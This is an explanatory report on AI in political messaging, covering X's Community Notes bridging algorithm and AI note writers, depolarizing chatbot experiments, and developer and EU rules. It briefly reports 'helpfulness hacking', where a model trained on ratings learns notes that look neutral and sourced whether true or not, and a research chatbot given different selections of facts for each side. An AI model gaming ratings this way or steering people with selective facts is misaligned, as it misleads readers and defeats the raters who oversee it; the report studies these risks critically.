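Eight supporters of the charge and two opponents rate both notes. All the supporters rate Note A "helpful", and both opponents rate it "not helpful". Half of each group rates Note B "helpful", and the other half rates it "somewhat helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.2, let every rater be equally lenient (i_u = 0), and let f_u be −1 for supporters and +1 for opponents.

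For Note A, the model has to satisfy two equations:

> supporters: 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1
>
> opponents: 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5. For Note B, both camps average 0.75, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.55:

| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Average of all ten ratings | Note term i_n | Note viewpoint f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
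| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Note A would win under an ordinary average. The bridging rule publishes only Note B, and in this simplified version it would still do so if Note A had another 80 enthusiastic supporters. The Habermas Machine's voting rule gives the minority less protection here, because eight supporters could have outvoted two opponents.

The real algorithm also pulls every estimate toward zero. A note with few ratings can't overcome that pull (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*), so a good note that few people see may never reach 0.4.

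Bridging seems to select useful notes. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey experiments, people who saw the selected notes were less likely to agree with the misleading claims in posts, and Twitter users who saw the notes were less likely to share the posts. These tests measured understanding and sharing, so they don't show whether the notes made anyone less hostile to the other side.

### Training a writer on the community's ratings

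Bakker and several of X's own staff were among those who proposed opening the system to AI. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argued that both people and language models should write notes but that only people should rate them. They also suggested training the models on those ratings, which they called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*:

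1. A reward model predicts how raters with various viewpoints would rate a draft.
2. The system works out from these predictions what note term i_n the draft would probably receive.
3. Reinforcement learning then uses the predicted i_n as its reward.

Developers usually train models on preferences from a small group of paid labellers, who may share a point of view. Here the reward comes from a large community whose members are known to disagree, so a draft that pleases only one side gets little reward.

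Li and colleagues expected that a model might settle on one bland, inoffensive style, so they suggested an extra reward for novel styles and framings. They also expected that it might learn "helpfulness hacking", which means writing notes that look neutral and well sourced whether or not they are true. Wen's team had seen something similar in a model trained on human approval. Li and colleagues suggested showing raters a debate between AIs about the note to counter such hacking.

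X has since put much of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team runs. It drafts notes on posts that users have flagged, using two versions of the Grok model, one of them further trained on what people previously found helpful. For each version, a classifier picks the best of up to three drafts. Other models then discard drafts that they predict raters will reject. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

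Outside developers can also run AI writers, but X limits how many notes they can submit. The limit depends on a writer's *hit rate*, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Developers who want to submit many notes therefore have a reason to avoid ones that will split the raters, even if they don't train a model on the score.

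### How AI-written notes have performed

The first AI writer joined in September 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the next seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, compared notes from February to May 2026. Li and Bakker ran their own writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. The table gives the share of notes that raters found helpful enough for X to show publicly:

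| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues: all notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The comparison in the first two rows is skewed toward the AI writers because they receive posts that users have already flagged, whereas people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees or rates. Human notes did better on posts that had both kinds, but that comparison is also unfair because people had usually written first, and earlier notes collect more ratings.

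To remove this advantage, Li and Bakker reran the scoring algorithm using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. A separate comparison used raters who had judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Of their verdicts, 71% were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. AI notes seem to be slightly better than human ones when people see both, but their lead is much smaller than in the first two rows.

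On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters also scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. An AI writer can raise its average rating this way without getting better at writing notes that both sides accept. Compared with human notes, raters were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased (15% versus 22%) and more likely to call them unnecessary (37% versus 26%), often because the AI had corrected a joke.

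AI has greatly increased the programme's output. In June 2026, the Community Writer alone produced 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more helpful notes per day than just before AI writers arrived, according to Miller and colleagues. People still cover posts that the models miss, since no AI writer had proposed a note on 30% of the posts that received a helpful one in June.

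Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* raises concerns about this concentration, reporting that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in early May 2026. The choice of topics and languages then depends on how a handful of operators set up their software. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that the growing number of these notes shows that people clearly value them. His reply addresses the quality of the notes that appear, but not any topics or languages the bots neglect, because raters can only vote on notes that have been written.

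X has also tried *collaborative notes*, which work more like the Habermas Machine. Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. As in Tessler's experiments, the feedback improved the text. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. De and colleagues point to a lack of ratings. The typical collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 23 for the typical human-written note, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. In the Habermas Machine's groups, the people who critiqued a draft also judged the revision, and the researchers paid them to stay.

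### Bland statements and divisive truths

Supporters and opponents of the charge would both approve of the sentence "Traffic affects everyone, and any solution should be fair," but it is useless because nobody learns anything from it. Community Notes has some protection against such text because a note has to correct a particular post, and raters can mark it as missing the key points. A letter or speech has no such requirement, so a model writing one to get a high bridging score could much more easily produce empty text.

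The opposite problem is a true statement that one camp doesn't want to hear. A note saying that councillors who oppose the charge took donations from car-park owners may be accurate, well sourced and relevant, but opponents of the charge may still rate it unhelpful. R Street Institute describes a filter on X that holds back notes whose support comes mostly from one side, even if most ratings are positive. Political notes also reach the public less often. Among notes by human writers, 5.7% of political notes did, compared with 8.9% of all notes, though some of the gap may be because the political notes were worse.

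Filters that predict how raters will vote can remove an accurate but divisive note before anyone votes on it. In the largest of its four feeds of posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June 2026 and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. Many of the discarded drafts were probably wrong or unnecessary. But some of the filters estimate whether raters are likely to find a note helpful, so they would also tend to discard correct notes that would divide raters.

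Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. If both camps wrongly believe that the charge would apply at weekends, a note that repeats this could score well. Wojcik and colleagues recognized that people might reward notes merely for fitting what they already believed. However, Miller and colleagues cite a study of published notes on one subject, COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Volunteers can look up a note's sources before they rate it, which probably helps. A model trained to predict ratings does not check sources unless a developer adds that step.

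### Raters who want a note to fail

A rule that requires both camps to agree gives each of them a veto. To test how easily people could abuse it, Truong and colleagues fed simulated ratings into X's actual algorithm. Some of the simulated raters deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The algorithm filters out people whose ratings keep departing from the consensus, and this worked while these raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of the total and always rated this way, they shifted the consensus even without coordinating, so the filter stopped catching them and no helpful notes were published.

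Real saboteurs may be less consistent, but some do organize. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note as unhelpful. The note refuted one of the channel's claims about Jacqueline Kennedy and had already reached helpful status. About a day later, it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but the researchers found at least twenty other similar appeals from this channel and another.

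Many good notes go unpublished even when all raters are honest. In simulations with a realistic number of ratings per note and no raters acting in bad faith, the algorithm consistently left more than 40% of the deserving notes unpublished. When every simulated rater rated every note, in a smaller test with more uniform notes, it missed only 1.3%. A shortage of ratings therefore probably causes much of the problem. On X itself, only 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted in the four years up to January 2025 were ever published, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who were going to see the post had seen it. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than the 10 ratings that a note effectively needs to be published.

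### What a communicator's assistant could borrow

The congestion-charge campaigner can't test her letter by asking both camps whether they agree with it, because one camp opposes the charge. The Habermas Machine predicts whether group members will agree with a statement, but Community Notes contributors rate whether a note is helpful, and someone can find a note helpful while disliking its implications. She could likewise ask supporters and commuters whether a draft is fair, including to their own side, since a commuter can say yes and still oppose the charge.

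She would then have to decide how to use the answers. Suppose an assistant writes three drafts and predicts how fair each camp would find them, from 0 to 100, and how far they would move commuters toward the charge:

| | Fair, say supporters | Fair, say commuters | Lower of the two | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter about a "selfish few" | 85 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| The honest letter with the £1,300 | 78 | 65 | 65 | 5 |
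| "Traffic affects everyone, and any solution should be fair" | 80 | 78 | 78 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes the lower rating picks the third draft, which won't persuade anyone. If it instead picks the most persuasive draft with both ratings at 60 or above, it chooses the honest letter. A minimum bridging score rules out insulting drafts without rewarding empty ones. The assistant still needs the accuracy check, since both camps might find a false letter fair.

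The note's viewpoint term, f_n, would also be useful to her as a warning. If a draft's f_n is strongly one-sided, she learns that her supporters like it for reasons commuters don't share. She may decide to send it anyway. For example, the fact about the councillors' donations would probably trigger the warning, but she might reasonably think that voters should know it.

She could take the private critique from the Habermas Machine. A few commuters would read the draft, say what they find unfair or missing, and judge the revision. Experience with collaborative notes on X suggests asking the same people both times, since most volunteers there didn't return for the second version. She would also want real commuters rather than simulated ones, at least to check the assistant's predictions, because Feroz and Kunst's simulated readers reacted more strongly than real readers did.

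X's own viewpoint scores would be of little use here because they mostly separate left from right, while a dispute over a congestion charge may divide people who drive to work from people who take the bus. She would have to collect ratings from the two groups she wants to bridge. Someone determined to stop the charge has a reason to rate every letter as unfair, so she would do better to invite commuters at random than to accept ratings from anyone who turns up.

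## Chatbots that argue people toward moderate positions

A bridging score identifies text that both camps accept without changing their views. A chatbot can instead try to change those views so that the camps disagree less. Depolarization then becomes a kind of persuasion, and somebody has to decide which position counts as moderate.

### Moderating views on Ukraine

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans discuss aid to Ukraine with GPT-4o for up to six minutes in December 2024. Participants first chose one of seven policies, ranging from ending all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). Walter treated option 4, keeping support at its current level, as the moderate position and excluded people who already held it. He instructed one chatbot to persuade people of option 4 and another to make them more confident in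 the view they already held.

| After the conversation | Chatbot that confirmed views | Chatbot that moderated views |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward option 4 | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Kept the same position | 83.7% | 62.1% |
| Moved away from option 4 | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Switched sides at the same distance | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Walter's main result is that issue polarization fell by about 20 percentage points. This is based on an estimate that people's distance from option 4, the middle of the scale, fell by 0.39 steps compared with the confirming chatbot. That distance can range from 0 to 3, so the fall is 13% of the possible range. The reported figure probably means a fall of about 20% from the starting distance, which would be correct if the average participant began two steps from the middle. The confirming chatbot hardly changed its users' positions, so little of the estimated effect could come from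 it making them more extreme.

About a month later, Walter contacted the participants again under another researcher's name, with a redesigned survey, so that they wouldn't connect the two studies. About 70% answered, and the effect was still statistically significant.

Feelings toward opponents changed much less. The moderating chatbot had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt toward someone with a very different opinion, or on whether they thought such people shared their moral values. Its users reported a better understanding of opponents than the other group did, but they had already scored 2.5 points higher on that question before the conversation, and Walter compared only the scores afterwards.

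### A chatbot, a paid opponent and a page of text

The second experiment, in August 2025, was about whether the US should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. Some participants talked to a moderating chatbot. Others talked to a human persuader, another participant from the opposite side of the issue who was offered a $1 bonus for success. A third group read a page with five arguments for immigration and five against. The chatbot and the human persuaders could draw on the same ten arguments.

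| | Participants | Change in distance from the middle (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 287 | −0.14 |
| Human persuader | 283 | −0.10 (within margin of error) |
| Page of arguments | 277 | −0.24 |

The differences between the groups are within the margin of error, so the chatbot did about as well as an amateur with a small bonus, and no better than a page of text. People enjoyed the chatbot more and felt it addressed their concerns better. Neither predicted whether they changed their minds, but learning something new and trusting the source did.

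It is unclear how much effect any of the three had, because every group received some form of persuasion. People at the ends of a scale can only move inward, so careless answers alone would reduce the average distance from the middle. The human persuaders themselves moved 0.12 steps toward the middle, almost as far as the people who talked to the chatbot.

Conversations with the chatbot raised people's belief that opponents share their moral values by 2.9 points out of 100, while conversations with a human lowered it by 2.6 points, a change within the margin of error. Part of this contrast may come from expectations. Before the conversations began, people who knew they would talk to a person rated opponents about 9 points more warmly than the other groups did, and some of that goodwill may have faded. At the end, participants could share $1 with someone from the other side, and every group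 gave between 20 and 25 cents on average.

### Polite and blunt counterarguments

If a chatbot's arguments can moderate people's positions without warming their feelings, its manner may matter more for the feelings. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants answered questions about Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and GPT-4o mini argued against each person's most extreme answer. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and ended each message by showing interest in their view, for example with a question. A control group chatted about firefighters.

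Compared with the control group, the blunt chatbot moved people 0.28 standard deviations toward the middle of the scale and the listening chatbot moved them 0.27, although the first experiment alone did not detect this effect. But people who talked to the listening chatbot ended up warmer toward opponents, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group and 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot's users. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder toward opponents while moving their positions toward the middle.

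A third version, tested only in the first experiment, used hedging and acknowledgment but not listening. Its users felt warmer toward opponents than the blunt chatbot's users did, but no warmer than the control group. Listening may be the part that matters, although one experiment is weak evidence for that. All these measurements came right after the conversation.

Across all groups, people's distance from the middle fell by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 5, but it fell only about 0.3 more with the arguing chatbots than in the control group. The control group, who talked about firefighters and heard no arguments, must therefore have moved 0.3 to 0.4 points toward the middle. Hruschka and Appel had picked each person's most extreme answer, and an unusually extreme answer tends to be milder when the question is asked again. A similar drift could explain some of the change in Walter's immigration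 experiment.

### When one side converts the other

The chatbots in Hruschka and Appel's experiments argued against whatever the participant believed, without promoting a moderate position, and issue polarization still fell. Ordinary persuasion can therefore count as depolarization, even if only one side changes its views.

Suppose supporters of the congestion charge and commuters are equally numerous, and everyone within a camp gives the same answer:

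| | Supporters | Commuters | Gap | Average distance from 50 | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 55 |
| Both camps compromise | 65 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| Only commuters move | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Only supporters move | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| All commuters convert | 80 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 80 |

The gap shrinks from 50 to 20 whether the camps compromise, the commuters give way or the supporters do. It disappears if the campaigner converts every commuter. The standard deviation, another common measure of spread, is half the gap in this example, so it is also the same in the first three cases.

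Distance from the midpoint does register complete conversion, rising from 25 to 30. But it gives a compromise the same score as a retreat by the supporters alone. The car-park owners could run a chatbot that talks only to supporters of the charge and truthfully advertise that it reduces polarization. The drop in average support from 55 to 40 would reveal what they were doing.

In Walter's first experiment, the gap between liberals and conservatives who talked to the moderating chatbot fell from 1.86 steps to 1.58. Liberals moved 0.17 steps toward less aid, and conservatives moved 0.11 steps toward more. The gap barely changed among those who talked to the confirming chatbot.

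Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, counted any movement toward the opposite side as depolarization, a measure that conversion satisfies even more easily. By that standard, a supporter of the charge who drops from 80 to 0 has depolarized by 80 points, although she ends up further from the middle.

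The 527 participants argued for or against their own view, either with a chatbot that took the opposing side or alone in an essay. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who defended it in an essay. Those who argued against their own view moved no further with a chatbot than without one. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are rough, but they fit the other experiments, in which the chatbot changed people's positions when it supplied the opposing arguments.

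### Who chooses the middle?

Walter calls the centre of the scale a natural, neutral reference point. In an earlier version of the paper, Walter concedes that treating the current level of aid as the unpolarized position is debatable, but defends the choice because people generally prefer the status quo and because option 4 was the most popular answer before the study excluded those who chose it.

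Neither reason makes the position neutral. If the US had halved its aid the month before, "the current level" would have meant half as much, and the same chatbot would have treated people who preferred the old level as needing moderation. Walter suggests that public bodies such as Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education could offer such chatbots. A state agency using the Ukraine prompt would be persuading citizens to support their government's existing policy.

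On immigration, the middle depended on the wording of the question. It was the halfway point between agreeing and disagreeing that the US should admit fewer immigrants. If the statement had been that the US should admit none, "in between" would have described a much more restrictive view.

The congestion charge has several possible middles, and whoever writes the scale can make either camp look moderate. The city has no charge now, so the status quo is £0, which is what the charge's opponents want. The middle of a scale from £0 to £6 is £3, while the middle of a scale from £0 to £12 is £6, the charge the campaigner already supports.

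In some disputes, a moderate position may not be worth promoting. Hruschka and Appel argue that reducing polarization is not a reasonable goal when one side's views run counter to a democratic constitution, as racist positions do, and that a depolarizing chatbot could make such views seem respectable. They therefore chose issues on which they thought more moderate views would help democracy. This precaution is sensible, but it requires a political judgment that a developer who adopted it would have to make for every new issue.

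### Different arguments for each side

Walter's Ukraine prompt contained nine arguments for people who wanted less aid and eight for people who wanted more. The chatbot had instructions to use the list that fitted the participant's starting position. The two lists don't sit comfortably together:

| | To people who wanted less aid | To people who wanted more aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Aid amounts to about 0.35% of a year's GDP, so "we don't pay all that much" | The US has given about $175 billion: "we pay a lot" |
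| Spending at home | A lack of political will, not aid to Ukraine, holds back spending on infrastructure and schools | The money could have gone to infrastructure and schools |
| Territory | Russian forces committed atrocities in places they occupied, such as Bucha | Ukraine may have to give up some territory to save lives |

The share of GDP is about $80 billion, less than half the sum the other side heard. The two figures cover different kinds of aid and different periods, so both could be correct, and Walter had all the arguments fact-checked. But giving the small figure to people who think aid costs too much and the large one to people who want to spend more misleads both groups, even if both figures are true. The arguments about spending at home come close to contradicting each other.

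Several arguments on the second list, such as the claim that Europe should take the lead, also support cutting aid. They give no reason to stop at the current level. The chatbot stopped there because option 4 was the goal in its prompt. It was at least open about this, since it was prompted to make clear that it favoured the moderate position. It was also prompted to make participants like it and to end the conversation only once they were convinced.

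The page of arguments in the immigration experiment was more transparent because it let readers weigh evidence from both sides. It cited one study in which immigration raised the wages of less-educated American workers and another in which wage growth slowed more in industries that gained more immigrant workers. Since the page did at least as well as the chatbot, moderating people's views may not require showing each side a different selection of facts.

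The moderating chatbot's prompt required it to correct participants' factual errors directly and politely. The confirming chatbot also had to correct errors, but in a way that supported the participant's existing view. Correcting an error doesn't change the chatbot's target, which is a problem when only one side is mistaken. Suppose commuters put their support for the congestion charge at 30 because they believe it will cost them £5,000 a year. When they learn that it will cost £1,300, they move to 45. The supporters had the right figure all along, so they stay at 80. A chatbot with a target of 50 would still have to talk them down by 30 points.

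An assistant would need no target if it corrected both camps' errors and accepted whatever positions they then took. In this example, it would shrink the gap from 50 to 35. In other cases, accurate information might widen the gap, and an assistant that put accuracy first would have to accept that.

### Changing how people see the other camp

A chatbot can also reduce polarization without changing anyone's position, which was the aim of the assistant that reworded messages about guns. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Americans chose an issue and discussed it with GPT-4.1, which spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers expected the largest effects when the chatbot took a position unusual for its party.

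Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, both an opposing-party chatbot that agreed and an own-party chatbot that disagreed reduced affective polarization. The reductions given earlier, 4.8 and 3.5 points respectively, exclude conversations about the economy. With those included, they are 5.3 and 3.1 points. The two chatbots also reduced perceived issue polarization, the gap people saw between the two parties' positions on the issue, by 9.6 and 4.6 points. Participants' own positions did not detectably change.

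At least four weeks later, nearly all of this had disappeared. The clearest remaining effect was that people who had talked to a dissenter from their own party still saw themselves as about 4 points further from that party on the issue. Participants had also been less satisfied with these conversations than with talking to an ally who agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.3 points lower with an opponent who agreed and 0.8 points lower with an ally who disagreed. Trust in AI was also lower.

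This approach avoids choosing a middle, but it can misrepresent the other party. The researchers told the chatbot to agree with participants whatever they believed. A Democrat with a view that hardly any Republicans share could therefore meet a "Republican" chatbot that agreed, and might come away with a false idea of what Republicans think. Participants seem to have sensed this, since they rated chatbots that broke expectations as less representative of the chatbots' supposed party.

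The congestion-charge campaigner could use the same idea honestly. If a survey found that a fifth of commuters support the charge, she could publish that number with statements from real drivers among them. Supporters who think all drivers are against them would learn that some agree with them, and commuters who favour the charge would learn that others do too. Nobody has tested whether this works as well as an invented partisan, but it wouldn't require her to give up the £6 or mislead anyone about who agrees with her.

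## Whose aim the assistant should serve

The campaigner wants commuters to accept a £6 charge, and her readers want accurate information about what it will cost them. The company that supplies her model also has rules about what the model may write for her.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October version forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups", such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Neither developers nor users can override this rule, but the model may still write advocacy for a broad audience, such as a candidate's speech. Someone who describes himself and asks the model to change his mind should get general arguments and relevant information. If the model tailored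 its persuasion to him, anyone could evade the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It now organizes the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model is still supposed to be objective by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one they would like and adopt it, as 林 reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026).

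*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage of the spec in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would be doing something close to this if it secretly pursued depolarization on behalf of a user who wanted to win an argument.

OpenAI's rules for customers are stricter than its rules for the model. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits lobbying and political campaigning, which it defines as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to create campaign emails or run a public chatbot. It also may not use ChatGPT to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human reviews each one. OpenAI's stated reason is that the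 public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, once had a similarly broad ban. Since September 2025, its usage policy has allowed more political writing while prohibiting deceptive uses and voter targeting. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should by default be even-handed on political subjects and should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. A persuasive essay written at a user's request isn't a lie under the constitution, because Claude isn't sincerely asserting its claims. On the day of the 2026 midterms, WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that both companies had pledged to fight election misinformation.

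If the city council decides on the congestion charge, the campaigner's letter falls outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, although the ban on lobbying may still cover it. If the city holds a referendum instead, the charge becomes a ballot measure, and she could use ChatGPT to write a speech for a public meeting but not to write a mass mailing or run the chatbot on her website.

The Spec's rule on manipulation restricts targeting, although personalization added little to persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg's team. The main reason to restrict targeting is that it lets a campaign give two groups different arguments, as Walter's Ukraine chatbot did, without either finding out.

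OpenAI's models also don't follow these rules reliably. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% and lower scores on some key rules, including the one against political manipulation. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) describes tests by the Washington Post in which ChatGPT wrote a fundraising email for a candidate but refused the same request later that day.

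### What EU law restricts

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they impair informed decision-making and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A letter promising drivers "up to 15 minutes" would probably not meet that threshold. The Act also lists systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, except for tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organizing a campaign's logistics.

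A separate EU regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation, regulation or votes, so it could cover an advertisement for a city's congestion charge. Advertisements it covers must identify their sponsor. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions.

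Neither law contains a general requirement that political messages be accurate or civil. Developers and communicators must decide that for themselves.

### The case for serving the sender

Advocacy is a legitimate part of politics. Nobody expects a speechwriter to argue the other side's case, and a model can give similar help to a campaigner who can't afford one. An assistant that produced only balanced text would most disadvantage people with no other help.

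One-sided messages also do less damage when opponents answer them. If the campaigner leaves out the £1,300 a year, the car-park owners can print it on their own leaflet. But many commuters will read only one leaflet, and no opponent answers what a chatbot tells a visitor in private.

Another argument is that an assistant with a hidden second aim betrays its user. Suppose the campaigner asks for the strongest possible letter, and her assistant quietly changes "£6" to "a fair charge" because opponents dislike the number. She would be signing a position she didn't choose. She might not notice the change, since the writers in Röttger's study seldom edited the AI's version of their opinion.

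This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it rules out only restraint that the assistant hides from the user. A lawyer argues for one client but may not lie to the court, and the client can know this from the start. Similarly, an assistant can tell the campaigner, "I left out the claim that only a selfish few oppose the charge, because most car commuters oppose it." It has refused part of her request, but she knows which part and can write the sentence herself.

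### The case for restraint

A persuasive letter benefits the campaigner, but it can harm her readers if it misleads them. A commuter who supports the charge because he expects to save 15 minutes a day may save only 4. A developer who trains an assistant on its users' ratings will hardly notice this harm, because the misled readers don't give the ratings. OpenAI promises in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT will avoid manipulating a user or concealing relevant facts to nudge them. That protects the campaigner when she talks to ChatGPT, but not the people who read what she writes with it.

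The harm grows with scale. If one listener in ten believes an exaggeration, a canvasser who repeats it at 40 doors misleads 4 people, and a letter to 50,000 homes misleads 5,000. Mass mailings had this reach long before AI, but a leaflet is the same for everyone, so opponents can read it and reply. A chatbot can tell thousands of people different things in private, and the campaign's opponents may never learn what it said. Many campaigns may also rely on the same few models, so one model's errors can recur in every campaign that uses it. Lin's team found that such errors can affect candidates unevenly.

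These harms are a clearer reason to require accuracy than to require depolarization. Supporters and opponents of the charge are both worse off if they have the wrong figure for its cost. Whether they would be better off with less conflict depends on what the conflict is about.

### Objections to depolarization as a goal

Many movements for justice have divided the public. In his 1963 letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King Jr. criticized white moderates for preferring "a negative peace which is the absence of tension". In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans viewed him unfavourably. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that research on polarization too often treats it as a harm in itself and pays too little attention to inequality. When a group demands equal standing and others resist, polarization rises, but the demand is not what threatens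 democracy. An assistant rewarded only for reducing polarization would have favoured quiet acceptance of segregation over the campaign against it.

This objection is most convincing when the goal is to reduce issue polarization. It is less convincing when the goal is to reduce hostility, since people can become less hostile without giving up part of their position. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe distinguishes an enemy, whom one wants to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas one fights but whose right to defend them one accepts. An assistant could try to keep opponents from becoming enemies without moving anyone toward the middle. The democratic reciprocity that Argyle's team measured is a similar idea.

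But reciprocity can also be too much to ask. If one side wants to take away the other's right to vote, telling the threatened side to show respect treats the two positions as equally legitimate. A dispute over a £6 charge doesn't raise this problem, and a developer would need some way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart.

Another objection is that civility norms favour the powerful. Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), argues that a preference for calm and orderly speech can exclude people who speak with anger or in a less educated style. Suppose a night-shift nurse with no bus service asks the council for an exemption and writes, "You people have no idea how we live." A politer version might keep her request but hide her anger, which the council ought to know about.

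Argyle's assistant partly avoided this problem because users could always send their original message. Politeness may not weaken arguments, since Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot moved people's positions about as far as the blunt one did. But a movement also needs its own supporters to turn up, and anger may help with that.

Giving both sides equal weight can also misstate the facts. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. An assistant rewarded for pleasing both camps could easily make the same mistake. It should check accuracy first and leave balance for questions of value. If the camps disagree about what the charge costs, the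 assistant shouldn't look for a figure in between.

These objections leave one modest aim, which is to avoid needless contempt without changing the facts or the writer's position. People will disagree about which contempt is needless, and that is a reason to let the writer decide.

### How people judge AI outreach

A communicator also has to consider how people react to being approached by an AI at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot. The table shows the average effects on seven-point scales:

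| | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (within margin of error) | −0.23 | +0.02 (within margin of error) | −0.03 (within margin of error) |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
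| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People objected to persuasion mainly because it threatened their freedom to form their own opinion. They objected to AI less for that reason than because they thought campaigns shouldn't operate that way. In both countries, people viewed the organization about 0.9 points more negatively when it used a chatbot to persuade than when it used a human to inform.

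Participants were nevertheless about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human. The campaigner might therefore get about as many conversations by using a chatbot but still damage her campaign's reputation, including among people who never use it. The damage would be greater among people who already consider AI risky. In Britain, using AI made views of the organization 0.63 points more negative when the campaign's aim was to inform people, but only 0.33 points when its aim was to persuade them. Britons who dislike political conversations were relatively more open to AI than other Britons.

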